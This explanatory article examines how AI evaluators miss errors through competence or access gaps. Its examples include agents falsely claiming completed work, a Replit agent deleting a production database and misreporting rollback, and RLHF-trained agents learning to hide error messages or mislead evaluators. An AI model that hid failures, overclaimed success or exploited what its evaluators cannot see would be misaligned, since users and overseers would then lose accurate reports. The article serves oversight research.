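# Competence gaps and access gaps between AI models and their human evaluators

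## Two reasons an evaluator can misjudge an AI model

Companies that build AI models use evaluators' judgements to train models, compare them and decide whether they are ready for release. An evaluator is a person who judges a model's output, or another model that does so in a person's place. Evaluators make mistakes for many ordinary reasons, such as boredom, but research on supervising capable models often focuses on two. The first is a competence gap, where the evaluator doesn't know enough to tell a good output from a bad one. The second is an access gap, where the evaluator knows enough but can't see the documents, program outputs or files needed to judge the output correctly.

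### A database with 2% missing

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that can run programs and change files as well as write text, to move its database of 200,000 customer records to a new system. The agent writes a script, runs it, and reports that the migration is complete and that all the records are in the new system. But 4,000 are missing, because the new system accepts each email address only once and the import program skipped records whose address another customer already had. The program printed a warning for each skipped record, then "import finished" at the end.

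Two database engineers and two salespeople now judge the agent's work. One engineer and one salesperson see only the agent's final report. The other two also get the logs and both databases.

The salesperson with only the report can judge whether it is clear and polite and addresses what the company asked for. He cannot catch the loss, because the report contains no sign of it and he would not know what else to ask for.

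The engineer with only the report does a little better. She knows that migrations can drop records, so she can mark the report down for giving no counts. But she cannot tell whether this migration lost anything, because a flawless one could have produced the same report. She has to give a faulty migration and a flawless one the same rating. Approving both lets the faulty one through, while refusing both also punishes agents that did the job properly.

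The salesperson with the logs and databases sees 4,000 warnings about a "uniqueness constraint". He doesn't know what that means, and the closing line looks fine, so he looks up a few customers. This check would expose an empty database, but it would probably miss a 2% loss. If he picks ten customers at random, the chance of finding all ten is 0.98^10, or about 82%. He is missing very little knowledge, and a colleague could have solved his problem by telling him to compare the two totals.

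The engineer with the logs and databases compares the totals, sees that 4,000 records are missing, and finds the reason in the warnings.

### Defining the gaps

An evaluator's *view* is everything she gets to see when asked for a judgement. She has a **competence gap** when the view contains everything relevant but she lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability to judge it. She has an **access gap** when she could judge the output but her view leaves out evidence that the model saw. In the example, the agent received the warnings while it worked, so the engineer who sees only the report has an access gap. The salesperson with the logs has a competence gap, and his colleague with only the report has both gaps. Any of the three may accept the faulty migration. Accepting a wrong output is called a *false approval*.

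An access gap can make the faulty run look identical to a flawless one, so no amount of thought will let the evaluator tell them apart. With a competence gap, the two runs look different, but the evaluator does not know what the difference means.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a nearly pure access gap. Human raters watched flat renderings of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping from the raters' viewpoint. Anyone can recognise a hand holding an object, so the raters lacked only another camera angle. At the other extreme, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers AI systems whose reasoning people could read in full and still not follow. It argues that a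 diligent reader can work through a human judge's 200-page opinion because reader and judge share a cognitive architecture. This is an argument about very large differences in capability, not a measurement, but it illustrates a competence gap that would remain even with perfect access.

Whether an evaluator has either gap depends on what she is asked about a particular output, so it makes little sense to call her qualified before specifying the question. The salesperson with only the report has neither gap when asked whether the report is courteous, but has both when asked whether the migration worked. Evaluation designers already separate questions in this way. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a test in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. A model with a scoring guide checks whether the agent showed empathy, which can be judged from the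 conversation alone. The conversation can't confirm the refund, so a separate check looks up whether its status is "processed".

Whether an evaluator misjudges a model also depends on the particular output. If the agent had written that it moved 196,000 of 200,000 records and that nothing was missing, the engineer who had only the report would have caught the contradiction.

### Reports, trajectories and the state of the world

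An evaluator of a chatbot that answers from memory can see little besides the answer, but an agent leaves much more to examine. Its *tool outputs* are whatever a search, program or other tool returned to it, such as the import warnings. Its *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. In practice, evaluators work from a recorded version, also called a transcript by Anthropic, that includes tool calls, intermediate results and the model's reasoning. The *environment state* is the actual condition of the files, accounts, programs or world that the agent acted on. For example, an agent may tell a customer that it has booked a flight, but it has done so only if the reservation exists in the database.

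An agent's final report often doesn't match its trajectory, the record of what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The researchers gave twelve models five file-review tasks and checked from the tool calls whether at least one distinctive line of every file had reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a complete review or did not mention the missing files. Runs with a false claim of completeness missed 58.2% of the planted defects, against 32.4% for runs that touched every file. The researchers built the tasks to be demanding, so the rates do not carry over to agent work in general, but they show that a reader can infer little from a confident report.

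*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the environment state in simulated customer-service tasks. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs. One agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it.

Such claims can have consequences before anyone checks them. In one run from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a travel agent clicked through a booking site without taking the snapshot it needed to see the page. It said it could see the reservation details, then added two flights to the user's real calendar. In a more damaging case, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live company database during a code freeze. The deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according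 to Fortune (2025), which drew on posts by the user, entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback would not work.

Tool outputs can be a poor guide to the state of the environment. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) tested agents on simulated business software in which a tool returns "operation success" while hidden rules change permissions and records in other databases. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test built on customer-management software, the agent likewise sees only what its tools return, never the raw customer data. Such an agent can be honestly mistaken, and an evaluator who reads its entire trajectory will make the same mistake. Since the model did not see the evidence either, this is not quite an access gap as defined above. The evaluator needs to check the database directly, which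 is why *CRM-Agent-Bench* grades the final state as well as the trajectory.

### From judgements to training

An evaluator's mistake matters most when a developer trains on it. The standard way to train on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper and colleagues break it into three steps:

1. People judge samples of the model's output, often by saying which of two answers they prefer.
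2. Developers fit a *reward model*, a second model that predicts those judgements.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model until it produces outputs that the reward model scores highly.

RLHF is now only one part of a model's later training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. He says it mainly improves a model's style and how well the model matches preferences that are hard to quantify.

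A little notation shows where the gaps enter. Casper and colleagues write a piece of feedback as

y = f(H, x, ε)

where H is the human, x is the example under judgement and ε is random noise. The reward model then learns to predict y from x. A competence gap is a defect in how H turns x into a verdict. An access gap is a defect in x, if x stands for what the person actually sees: the quality of the agent's work depends on something x does not contain, so no function of x can express it. The reward model receives only the finished judgements, and nothing in a single judgement marks which defect produced it.

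In the database example, the agent might produce two reports on the same faulty migration, one declaring it complete and the other stating that 4,000 records failed to transfer because of duplicate addresses. A salesperson who sees only the reports may well prefer the one that declares success, and so may a salesperson who has the logs but cannot understand them. The reward model learns from both salespeople's preferences to score confident announcements of success highly, and the agent learns to make such announcements, even if it has no intent to deceive.

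*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a software assistant learns to hide error messages because users rate a clean screen more highly. The paper also builds a formal model of feedback from such partial views. There is some evidence of this pressure outside thought experiments. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They suspect a similar cause for the false reports they measured, but they did not test this.

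### Models in the evaluator's place

Many experiments on evaluators use no human evaluators, partly because people are slower and more expensive than AI models. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, and one from an AI model less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares the two kinds of data, uses an estimate of $1.30 per human sample. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used models as judges on nine sets of questions and made about five million model calls, which would be an impractical amount of work for people.

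Researchers can also use models to create each gap on purpose. In some of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, the judge had to answer questions about an article that only the stronger models could read, which created an access gap. In others, all the models saw the same question, but the judge was a weaker model, which created a competence gap.

A weak model and a non-expert person may fail in different ways. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both kinds of judge on debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

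Those starting points are too far apart for a fair comparison, because the researchers had arranged for about half of the people to begin with a false belief about the topic. But they also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true belief in half of the cases and a false one in the rest. It then started at 52.3% and finished at 50.8%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained significantly under the same treatment. A result obtained with a model judge may therefore depend on which model the researchers chose, and it needs to be checked with human judges before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about people.

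### Why it matters which gap is at work

The two gaps need different remedies. A developer who notices a run of false approvals may still treat them as one problem, because both gaps lead evaluators to reward outputs that look good. Giving the salesperson the logs doesn't help, because he cannot interpret their 4,000 lines. Replacing him with an engineer achieves little if she still sees only the final report. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction among the problems of RLHF. They class missing information as tractable within the method, and the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental limitation. This seems right, provided that someone can show the evaluator the missing evidence.

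Advani tested whether extra information helps AI judges. Five models read customer-service trajectories and tried to tell false claims of success from true ones. None scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Advani then gave some of the judges the full task specification, which even the agent had not seen. The score of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, went from 0.640 to 0.632. Advani concludes that "judges do not lack information, they fail to use it".

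That claim is slightly too strong, because the judges never saw the final database, so an access gap may explain part of their difficulty. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on the same kind of text after training on labelled examples that the judges did not get, so the text did contain clues that they missed. This is not a fixed limit on model judges, and the five tested are no longer among the strongest. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a model judge that saw the tool calls could generally spot false claims of success.

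Limited time fits neither definition neatly. Suppose the engineer has the logs and both databases, but also has forty other migrations to check before lunch. She has no access gap, because the evidence is available to her, and no competence gap, because she could interpret it if she read it. Casper and colleagues list hurried mistakes separately from missing information and from hard tasks, but they add that limits on time, attention or care can produce "effective partial observability". For any page she doesn't open, the engineer is in much the same position as her colleague who has only the report, and a longer log would not help her. Skill does help, because she knows what to read first. She can compare the two totals in a minute, while the salesperson could spend the whole morning on the warnings without understanding them.

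## How a missing view distorts feedback

An engineer who sees only an agent's report has to rate her best guess about what happened. Lang and colleagues, whose software assistant learned to hide error messages, built a mathematical model of feedback based on such guesses. They used it to work out which behaviour training on that feedback favours, and how much correcting for the guesses could help.

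### Rating what probably happened

In the paper's main example, an agent works in a user's terminal, the window where people type commands. It has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on that card. The evaluator sees only a log of the messages the commands print.

At each step the world is in some *state*, such as "drivers installed" or "CUDA installation failed", and a run s is a sequence of these states. Each state has a reward that reflects what the evaluator cares about, and the *return* G(s) is the sum of the rewards along the run. (The general model can discount later rewards, but the examples don't.) Here the reward is 1 for installing the drivers, 10 for installing CUDA, and −5 for a failed CUDA installation. Installing both gives a return of 11, stopping after the drivers gives 1, and installing the drivers but then failing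 at CUDA gives −4.

Once the drivers are in place, the agent has three sensible options. It can stop. It can install CUDA with normal logging, which prints a message whether the installation succeeds or fails. Or it can install CUDA with error messages suppressed, which prints the usual message on success and nothing on failure. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts an extra r points. With r = 1, a run that installs the drivers and then hides a CUDA failure is worth −5.

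The log is the evaluator's *observation*, o = O(s). Two quite different runs produce a log that mentions only the drivers: the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the failure. The evaluator's *belief* B(s | o) is the probability she gives to run s after seeing log o. Call p_H the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. She values a log at its expected return under her belief:

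(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all runs s

For the drivers-only log with r = 1, this comes to (1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−5), or 1 − 6p_H. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure, she values the log at −2.

Her preferences follow these values. Shown two logs, she prefers o to o′ with probability

P(o ≻ o′) = σ(β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and β sets how reliably she picks the log she values more. RLHF researchers commonly use this model of choice, but with the true returns G(s) and G(s′) in place of the expected ones.

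### Why training favours runs that look good

A developer who runs standard RLHF leaves the belief out. They look for a return function G̃ such that σ(β[G̃(s) − G̃(s′)]) matches the evaluator's choices. Since σ never gives the same probability for two different inputs, each choice probability fixes the difference between two returns. With unlimited comparisons, and if a given run always produces the same log, G̃ has to equal

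G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

up to a constant. This is the *observed return*, the value that the evaluator puts on the run's log. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy π (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average observed return, J_obs(π). The developer wanted the highest average true return, J(π). Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model, ends up with the same target.

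Suppose CUDA installs successfully with probability p = 0.5, and take r = 1 and p_H = 0.5. The three options then score as follows.

| After installing the drivers | True return J | Observed return J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, log everything | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Logging everything is the best policy, but RLHF selects the one that hides errors. A successful installation looks the same either way, so the choice turns entirely on failures. The evaluator values a visible failure at −4 and a drivers-only log at 1 − p_H(5 + r). Hiding pays whenever the drivers-only log is worth more to her, which happens when

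p_H < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so she would have to be more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure before open logging earned the agent better ratings. If hidden failures carried an extra penalty of 20 points instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 20%. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents across a range of p_H and r values, and the agents' behaviour switched exactly at the predicted threshold.

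Suspicious evaluators can also distort feedback by underrating an agent that correctly stops early. Suppose installing CUDA succeeds only one time in ten. An attempt with open logging is then worth −2.5 on average, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers and collect its 1 point. But an evaluator with p_H = 0.9 values the resulting log at −4.4, because she thinks the agent is probably hiding something. The agent therefore gets better ratings on average by attempting CUDA with open logging, even though the attempt fails nine times in ten.

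A more trusting evaluator doesn't solve this, since below the threshold the agent goes back to hiding errors. Whatever the evaluator believes, stopping never looks best as long as CUDA has some chance of installing, because an attempt with errors suppressed produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

These two failures have names. To define them, Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's error about a run into an overestimate and an underestimate:

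E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) denote the averages over the runs that policy π produces. We compare π with a reference policy π_ref, which here is the truly best policy.

- **Deceptive inflation**: E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The evaluator overrates the agent more, and the agent scores better for it.
- **Overjustification**: E⁻(π) < E⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underrates the agent less, but the agent does worse work.

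With p = p_H = 0.5, the agent that hides errors raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5 and the observed return from 3.5 to 4.5, which is deceptive inflation. The agent that keeps attempting a hopeless installation in full view is overjustifying. It cuts the average underestimate from 5.4 to 0 but lowers the true return by 3.5 points. A PhD student does something similar if they spend a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leave no time to discuss what to do next.

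Neither definition mentions intent, so an agent can meet either one without having any representation of the evaluator.

The central theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that each state always produces the same observation. Suppose RLHF arrives at a policy π_obs that maximises J_obs but is not truly optimal, and that a truly optimal policy π* scores lower on J_obs. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to π*.

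The proof is short. For any run, at least one of E⁺(s) and E⁻(s) is zero, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy's runs gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Now π_obs has a higher J_obs than π* and a lower J, so the right-hand side is larger for π_obs than for π*. The left-hand side must be larger too, which rearranges to

[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] > 0

If two numbers have a positive sum, at least one of them is positive. So the evaluator overrates π_obs more than π* (deceptive inflation), underrates π_obs less than π* (overjustification), or both.

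Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result in terms of size. Let Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) be the evaluator's net error about a policy. Then

Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs)

A worse policy can win only if the evaluator's error favours it by at least as much as its true return falls short of the better policy's. Hiding wins in the CUDA example because the error favours it by 1.5 points and it lowers the true return by only 0.5.

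The theorem is little more than algebra. It describes what a failure must look like if one occurs, but not how often missing views cause failures. An overrated agent may still be the best one available, and Lang and colleagues construct a case where it is. The theorem also doesn't depend on why the evaluator erred, so ignorance would produce the same two patterns as a missing log.

### The agent that floods the log

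In the second installation example, nothing the evaluator could believe leads to the right behaviour. The agent installs Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the NumPy installer prints only errors, so a success leaves no trace in the log. A verbose setting prints a long record of a success, which lowers the score by r points because the evaluator would rather not read it. Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5 points, a verbose success 5 − r and a failure −1.

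Take p = 0.5 and r = 1 again. Installing NumPy quietly is worth 2 on average, installing it verbosely 1.5 and stopping 0. But a log that mentions only Python is now open to a flattering reading. Let p_D be the probability the evaluator gives, on seeing that log, to a quiet and successful NumPy installation. She then credits an agent that stopped after Python with 5p_D points that it never earned. Verbose installation has an observed return of p(6 − r) − 1, the same as its true return, so the agent stops when

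p_D > (p(6 − r) − 1)/5

and switches to verbose logging below that value. Here the threshold is 0.3. With a trusting evaluator (p_D = 0.9), stopping scores 4.5, quiet installation 1.75 and verbose installation 1.5. With a sceptical one (p_D = 0.1), the scores are 0.5, −0.25 and 1.5, and the agent floods the log to show that it did the work.

Quiet installation loses to stopping at both values of p_D, and would at any other, because it produces either the same silence as stopping or a visible error. The evaluator's belief determines only which wrong policy wins. In simulation, the learned behaviour matched the formula in all but four of the settings tested. In those four, the theory predicted that the agent would stop, but it logged verbosely.

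Flooding the log is plainly overjustification. Stopping after Python is deceptive inflation, but it also meets the definition of overjustification, because it removes a small underestimate (0.25 points) and lowers the true return. The term is a stretch here, since the agent skips half its task and says nothing to justify itself.

### What a developer could recover

Standard RLHF goes wrong here partly because it uses the wrong model of the evaluator. An obvious fix is to include her belief in the model. If the developer knows B exactly and has unlimited comparisons, the evaluator's choices reveal B·G, the values she assigns to logs, and the developer must infer G from those values.

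Sometimes this is impossible. Think of B as a matrix that converts the returns of runs into the values of logs. Its *kernel*, ker B, contains every return function that B converts to zero. Adding one of these to G changes what some runs are worth but leaves the value of every log as it was. Only some return functions can arise from adding up rewards for states, and these make up the set im Γ, where Γ is the map from rewards to returns. The **ambiguity** is the overlap of the two sets:

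ker B ∩ im Γ

Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ fits the evaluator's feedback if and only if G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ belongs to the ambiguity and c is a constant. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the feedback determines G up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Otherwise, several return functions fit the feedback equally well, and no learning method can identify the true one without a further assumption.

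The feedback in the CUDA example is ambiguous. A successful installation prints the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the evaluator's choices. Both are actually worth 10. Suppose the evaluator thinks they are equally likely. A return function that assigns 110 to success with errors suppressed and −90 to success with open logging has the same average, so it predicts the same choices. An agent trained on it will hide errors, even though the developer modelled the evaluator perfectly.

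The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The Python-only log could also come from either of two runs, but the evaluator's ratings of other logs determine what Python alone is worth. If she values the Python-only log at 4.5 points more than Python alone, and the developer knows that p_D = 0.9, then NumPy must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points.

Lang and colleagues tested the repair on four cases with a simulated evaluator, setting r = 1 throughout. They trained one reward model in the standard way and another that took B into account, then computed the best policy for each.

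| Case | Best policy | Standard RLHF | Corrected for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | Log everything | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 | Stop | Log everything | Stop |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_D = 0.9 | Install quietly | Stop | Install quietly |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_D = 0.1 | Install quietly | Install verbosely | Install quietly |

The correction fixed three of the four cases. In the fourth, CUDA with p = 0.5, the reward model still favoured hiding, which the ambiguity over successful installations had left possible.

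Counting three successes out of four slightly overstates how well the method works. The CUDA case with p = 0.1 has the same ambiguity, and the researchers attribute its good result to luck. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. The correction could also backfire, because in a case constructed for the paper, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ignoring the missing view. The test was also easier because the evaluator was simulated, which gave the researchers her exact choice probabilities and beliefs.

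### How far the assumptions hold

The model describes an idealized evaluator who knows what every outcome is worth, calculates expected values correctly, and makes only the random errors that σ allows. She has an access gap but no competence gap. Lang and colleagues expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as the ones they derive, which seems right.

An evaluator with a limited view cannot always teach an agent the best action by voting more cleverly. Suppose the agent can choose action a, b or c, and the results of b and c look identical to her. The result of c is the best, but c occasionally fails and produces the result of a, which looks different. If her votes favour the look that b and c share, the agent learns to choose b, because b always produces it. If her votes favour the look of a, the agent learns to choose a. Either way, it does not learn to choose c.

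If the evaluator knew the agent's policy exactly and updated her beliefs perfectly, J_obs(π) would equal J(π), and she would not be misled on average. For example, if she knows that the agent always attempts CUDA with errors suppressed, she can be certain from a drivers-only log that the attempt failed. Her p_H is then 1, and the observed return of hiding falls from 4.5 to its true value of 3. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that a person who knows an assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities about the world even if the assistant is withholding information from her. If the policy changes between rounds, the evaluator also needs to know the rule by which it changes.

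That is hard to satisfy during RLHF, where the policy changes in response to her feedback. If she learns from experience that agents hide errors, her p_H rises above 5/6 and training pushes the agent back to open logging. After a long run of honest logs, her suspicion may well fade, and then training favors hiding errors again.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators' beliefs can shift. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which priming people about an agent's capabilities changed their preferences. Those beliefs are about what an agent can do, whereas B concerns what it did in a particular run. But a person who thinks an agent is good at installing software will presumably judge a silent log more favorably.

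This makes the proposed repair difficult, because the developer has to know B, which means knowing a probability for every possible run given every possible log, and perhaps a different set for each evaluator. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error in B leads to only a small error in the inferred returns, but this guarantee weakens as B gets closer to having an ambiguity. They also doubt that people form beliefs about entire sequences of states.

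### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make the repair more realistic by assuming that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a program contains a security vulnerability. The evaluator's belief is a list of how strongly she thinks each feature is present, and her rating is the sum of those strengths, weighted by how much she likes each feature.

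In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. The developer knows what she takes each story to contain. For example, she thinks the first has rule-breaking and a moral lesson, and the third is scary and has a moral lesson. The ratings give four equations in four unknowns, which the developer solves to find that Alice scores rule-breaking at −2, non-linear storytelling at 2, scariness at 1 and moral lessons at −1. The developer can then predict how she would rate other stories.

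This version also covers competence gaps. Suppose a reviewer reads four blocks of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. She believes none of the four has a vulnerability, so her ratings carry no information about how much she minds vulnerabilities. A return function that rewards vulnerabilities would fit her feedback perfectly. If she also rates a fifth block and spots a vulnerability in it, the ambiguity disappears, even though she still misses the vulnerability in the earlier block.

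This result means that an evaluator can provide usable feedback without judging every output correctly. But someone has to know that she missed the vulnerability, and they could have told her about it. The method would be more useful if that knowledge came from a source that a developer can use but can't easily show to a person.

Lang and Forré suggest using large general-purpose AI models to supply both the features of a run and the evaluator's beliefs about them. The result would have to be able to express every combination of returns and feedback that her real beliefs allow, and leave no ambiguity, but it would not have to match those beliefs exactly. They are encouraged by research that extracts human-readable concepts from the internal activity of language models. The proposal is preliminary, and they report no experiments on it.

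Li and colleagues are sceptical of this line of work because, they argue, hand-specified beliefs do not carry over to agents that work in free-form text. They train a second model to read the agent's full trajectory and report anything deceptive, so they do not need to model what the evaluator believes. A fixed verifier checks each report, and the agent loses reward for every deception the verifier confirms. Deception no longer brings a net gain in reward once the expected penalty exceeds Δ(π) − Δ(π*), the advantage the policy gets from the evaluator's errors.

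They tested this on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. The method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing test. It also improved the rate of success without deception by 15.3% on questions that required searching and by 39.8% on a simulated shopping site. This evidence is better than what belief modelling has so far, because it comes from language models rather than a toy world with seven states. However, the method avoids the missing-view problem by giving a model the evidence that the evaluator lacks. Lang and colleagues mention similar options, such as combining easily collected judgements from a partial view with harder-to-collect ones from a full view, or letting evaluators question the model about what happened.

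### Withholding information from people for their own good

In the examples so far, hiding things has improved the agent's ratings. Emmons and colleagues ask what an assistant would do if it shared the person's goals and cared about how things actually turned out for her.

In one example, an assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and averages 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors. RLHF produced an agent that hides its errors in much the same task, but here the payoff depends on what the user does with the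 information rather than on how she rates the log.

Even so, a perfectly loyal assistant sometimes has reason to withhold information, and Emmons and colleagues identify three such reasons:

- **To pass on what it knows.** A user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and the assistant removes the ones that it knows will clash with her other software.
- **To learn what she wants.** A user picks between two computers, and the assistant misdescribes one of them so that her choice reveals a preference it will need later.
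- **To make her decision easier.** A user must choose between two settings, and the assistant shows her a short summary instead of the full manual.

The user who needs an easier decision follows the same choice rule as Lang and colleagues' evaluator, so she makes more mistakes when two options are close in value. Suppose the better setting is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. If she reads the manual, she learns the exact values, and with β = 1 she averages about 3.86 points. If she reads the summary, she learns only which setting is better, so she always compares an expected 4 with 0 and averages about 3.93.

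Communication removes some of these incentives. If the assistant can send the user any message, it can tell her which versions will clash, and it no longer needs to doctor the list. If she can also tell it her preferences, it doesn't need to misdescribe the computers. The researchers add that real communication takes time and effort, and that people and assistants may fail to understand each other.

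They also simulated a choice among five products. The user saw one attribute of each product, while the assistant saw another attribute of some of them and could hide products from her. When the assistant had no private information, every additional product it hid made the user worse off. The more private information it had, the more useful hiding products became. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect making the choice for her.

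A developer who finds an agent filtering what its user sees therefore can't conclude from this alone that the agent is inflating its ratings. The filtering may not be helpful either, because an agent trained on those ratings may not share the user's goals.

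## How limited skill or time distorts feedback

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. She can read the code and run it, so she has all the information she needs to check it. She tries it on 3, 1, 2 and on 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, gets the right answer both times and approves it. But the function sorts the list and returns the middle element, which works only when the list has an odd length. On 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5. A test with four numbers would have exposed the mistake, but she didn't think to try one.

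### Training on the checks an evaluator can perform

Let K be the set of checks an evaluator can carry out in the time she has, such as running a test, looking up a fact or asking herself whether an argument hangs together. If outputs x and x′ give the same results on every check in K, she will on average rate them the same:

R(x) = R(x′)

This holds even if x is correct and x′ is not. The evaluator who saw only a log was in a similar position, because two runs with the same log had the same observed return. As in that case, the model gains nothing from improvements that no check in K can detect, and it gains from anything that gets a wrong output past those checks.

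Unlike the contents of a log, K depends on the evaluator. It grows when she gets another ten minutes or when a colleague reminds her to try lists of even length, and it shrinks when she is tired.

Suppose that before training, the model writes a correct median function 40% of the time, the odd-length version 15% of the time, and a version that forgets to sort the list 45% of the time. The programmer's two tests catch the unsorted version, so she approves 15 of every 60 wrong functions, a false approval rate of 25%. Training on her verdicts then eliminates the unsorted version. If the other two stay in proportion, 73% of the functions are now correct, but she approves every wrong one, so her false approval rate is 100%. The rate rose because training removed the mistakes she could catch, not because she became worse at judging code.

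On a harder problem, the model might be unable to write correct functions more often and instead replace the unsorted version with the odd-length one. Her approval rate would then rise from 55% to 100% while correctness stayed at 40%. Her false approval rate is 100% in both cases, so a researcher also has to measure correctness to know whether training helped.

### An experiment with human evaluators

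Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both before and after training, using two tasks. In the reading task, the model chooses between two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for its choice. The passages come from the QuALITY dataset and average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). In the programming task, the model writes a Python program to solve an algorithm puzzle from the APPS dataset. The puzzles have an average of 34 tests each, and a program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its puzzle.

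| | Reading | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Model before RLHF | Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on example arguments | DeepSeek-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on example programs |
| Evaluators | 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students | 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering |
| Time per item | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Evaluator's view | Passage, question, both answers, the model's argument | Problem and program, with the option to run tests |

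The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model, trained to imitate the verdicts of people who had no time limit when judging answers and arguments. The other used a general reward model, trained on 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

For programming, the researchers did not have enough human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person and another and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

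Evaluators stated how confident they were that an output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The study drew 250 questions per task and measured false approvals only on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approvals |
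|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

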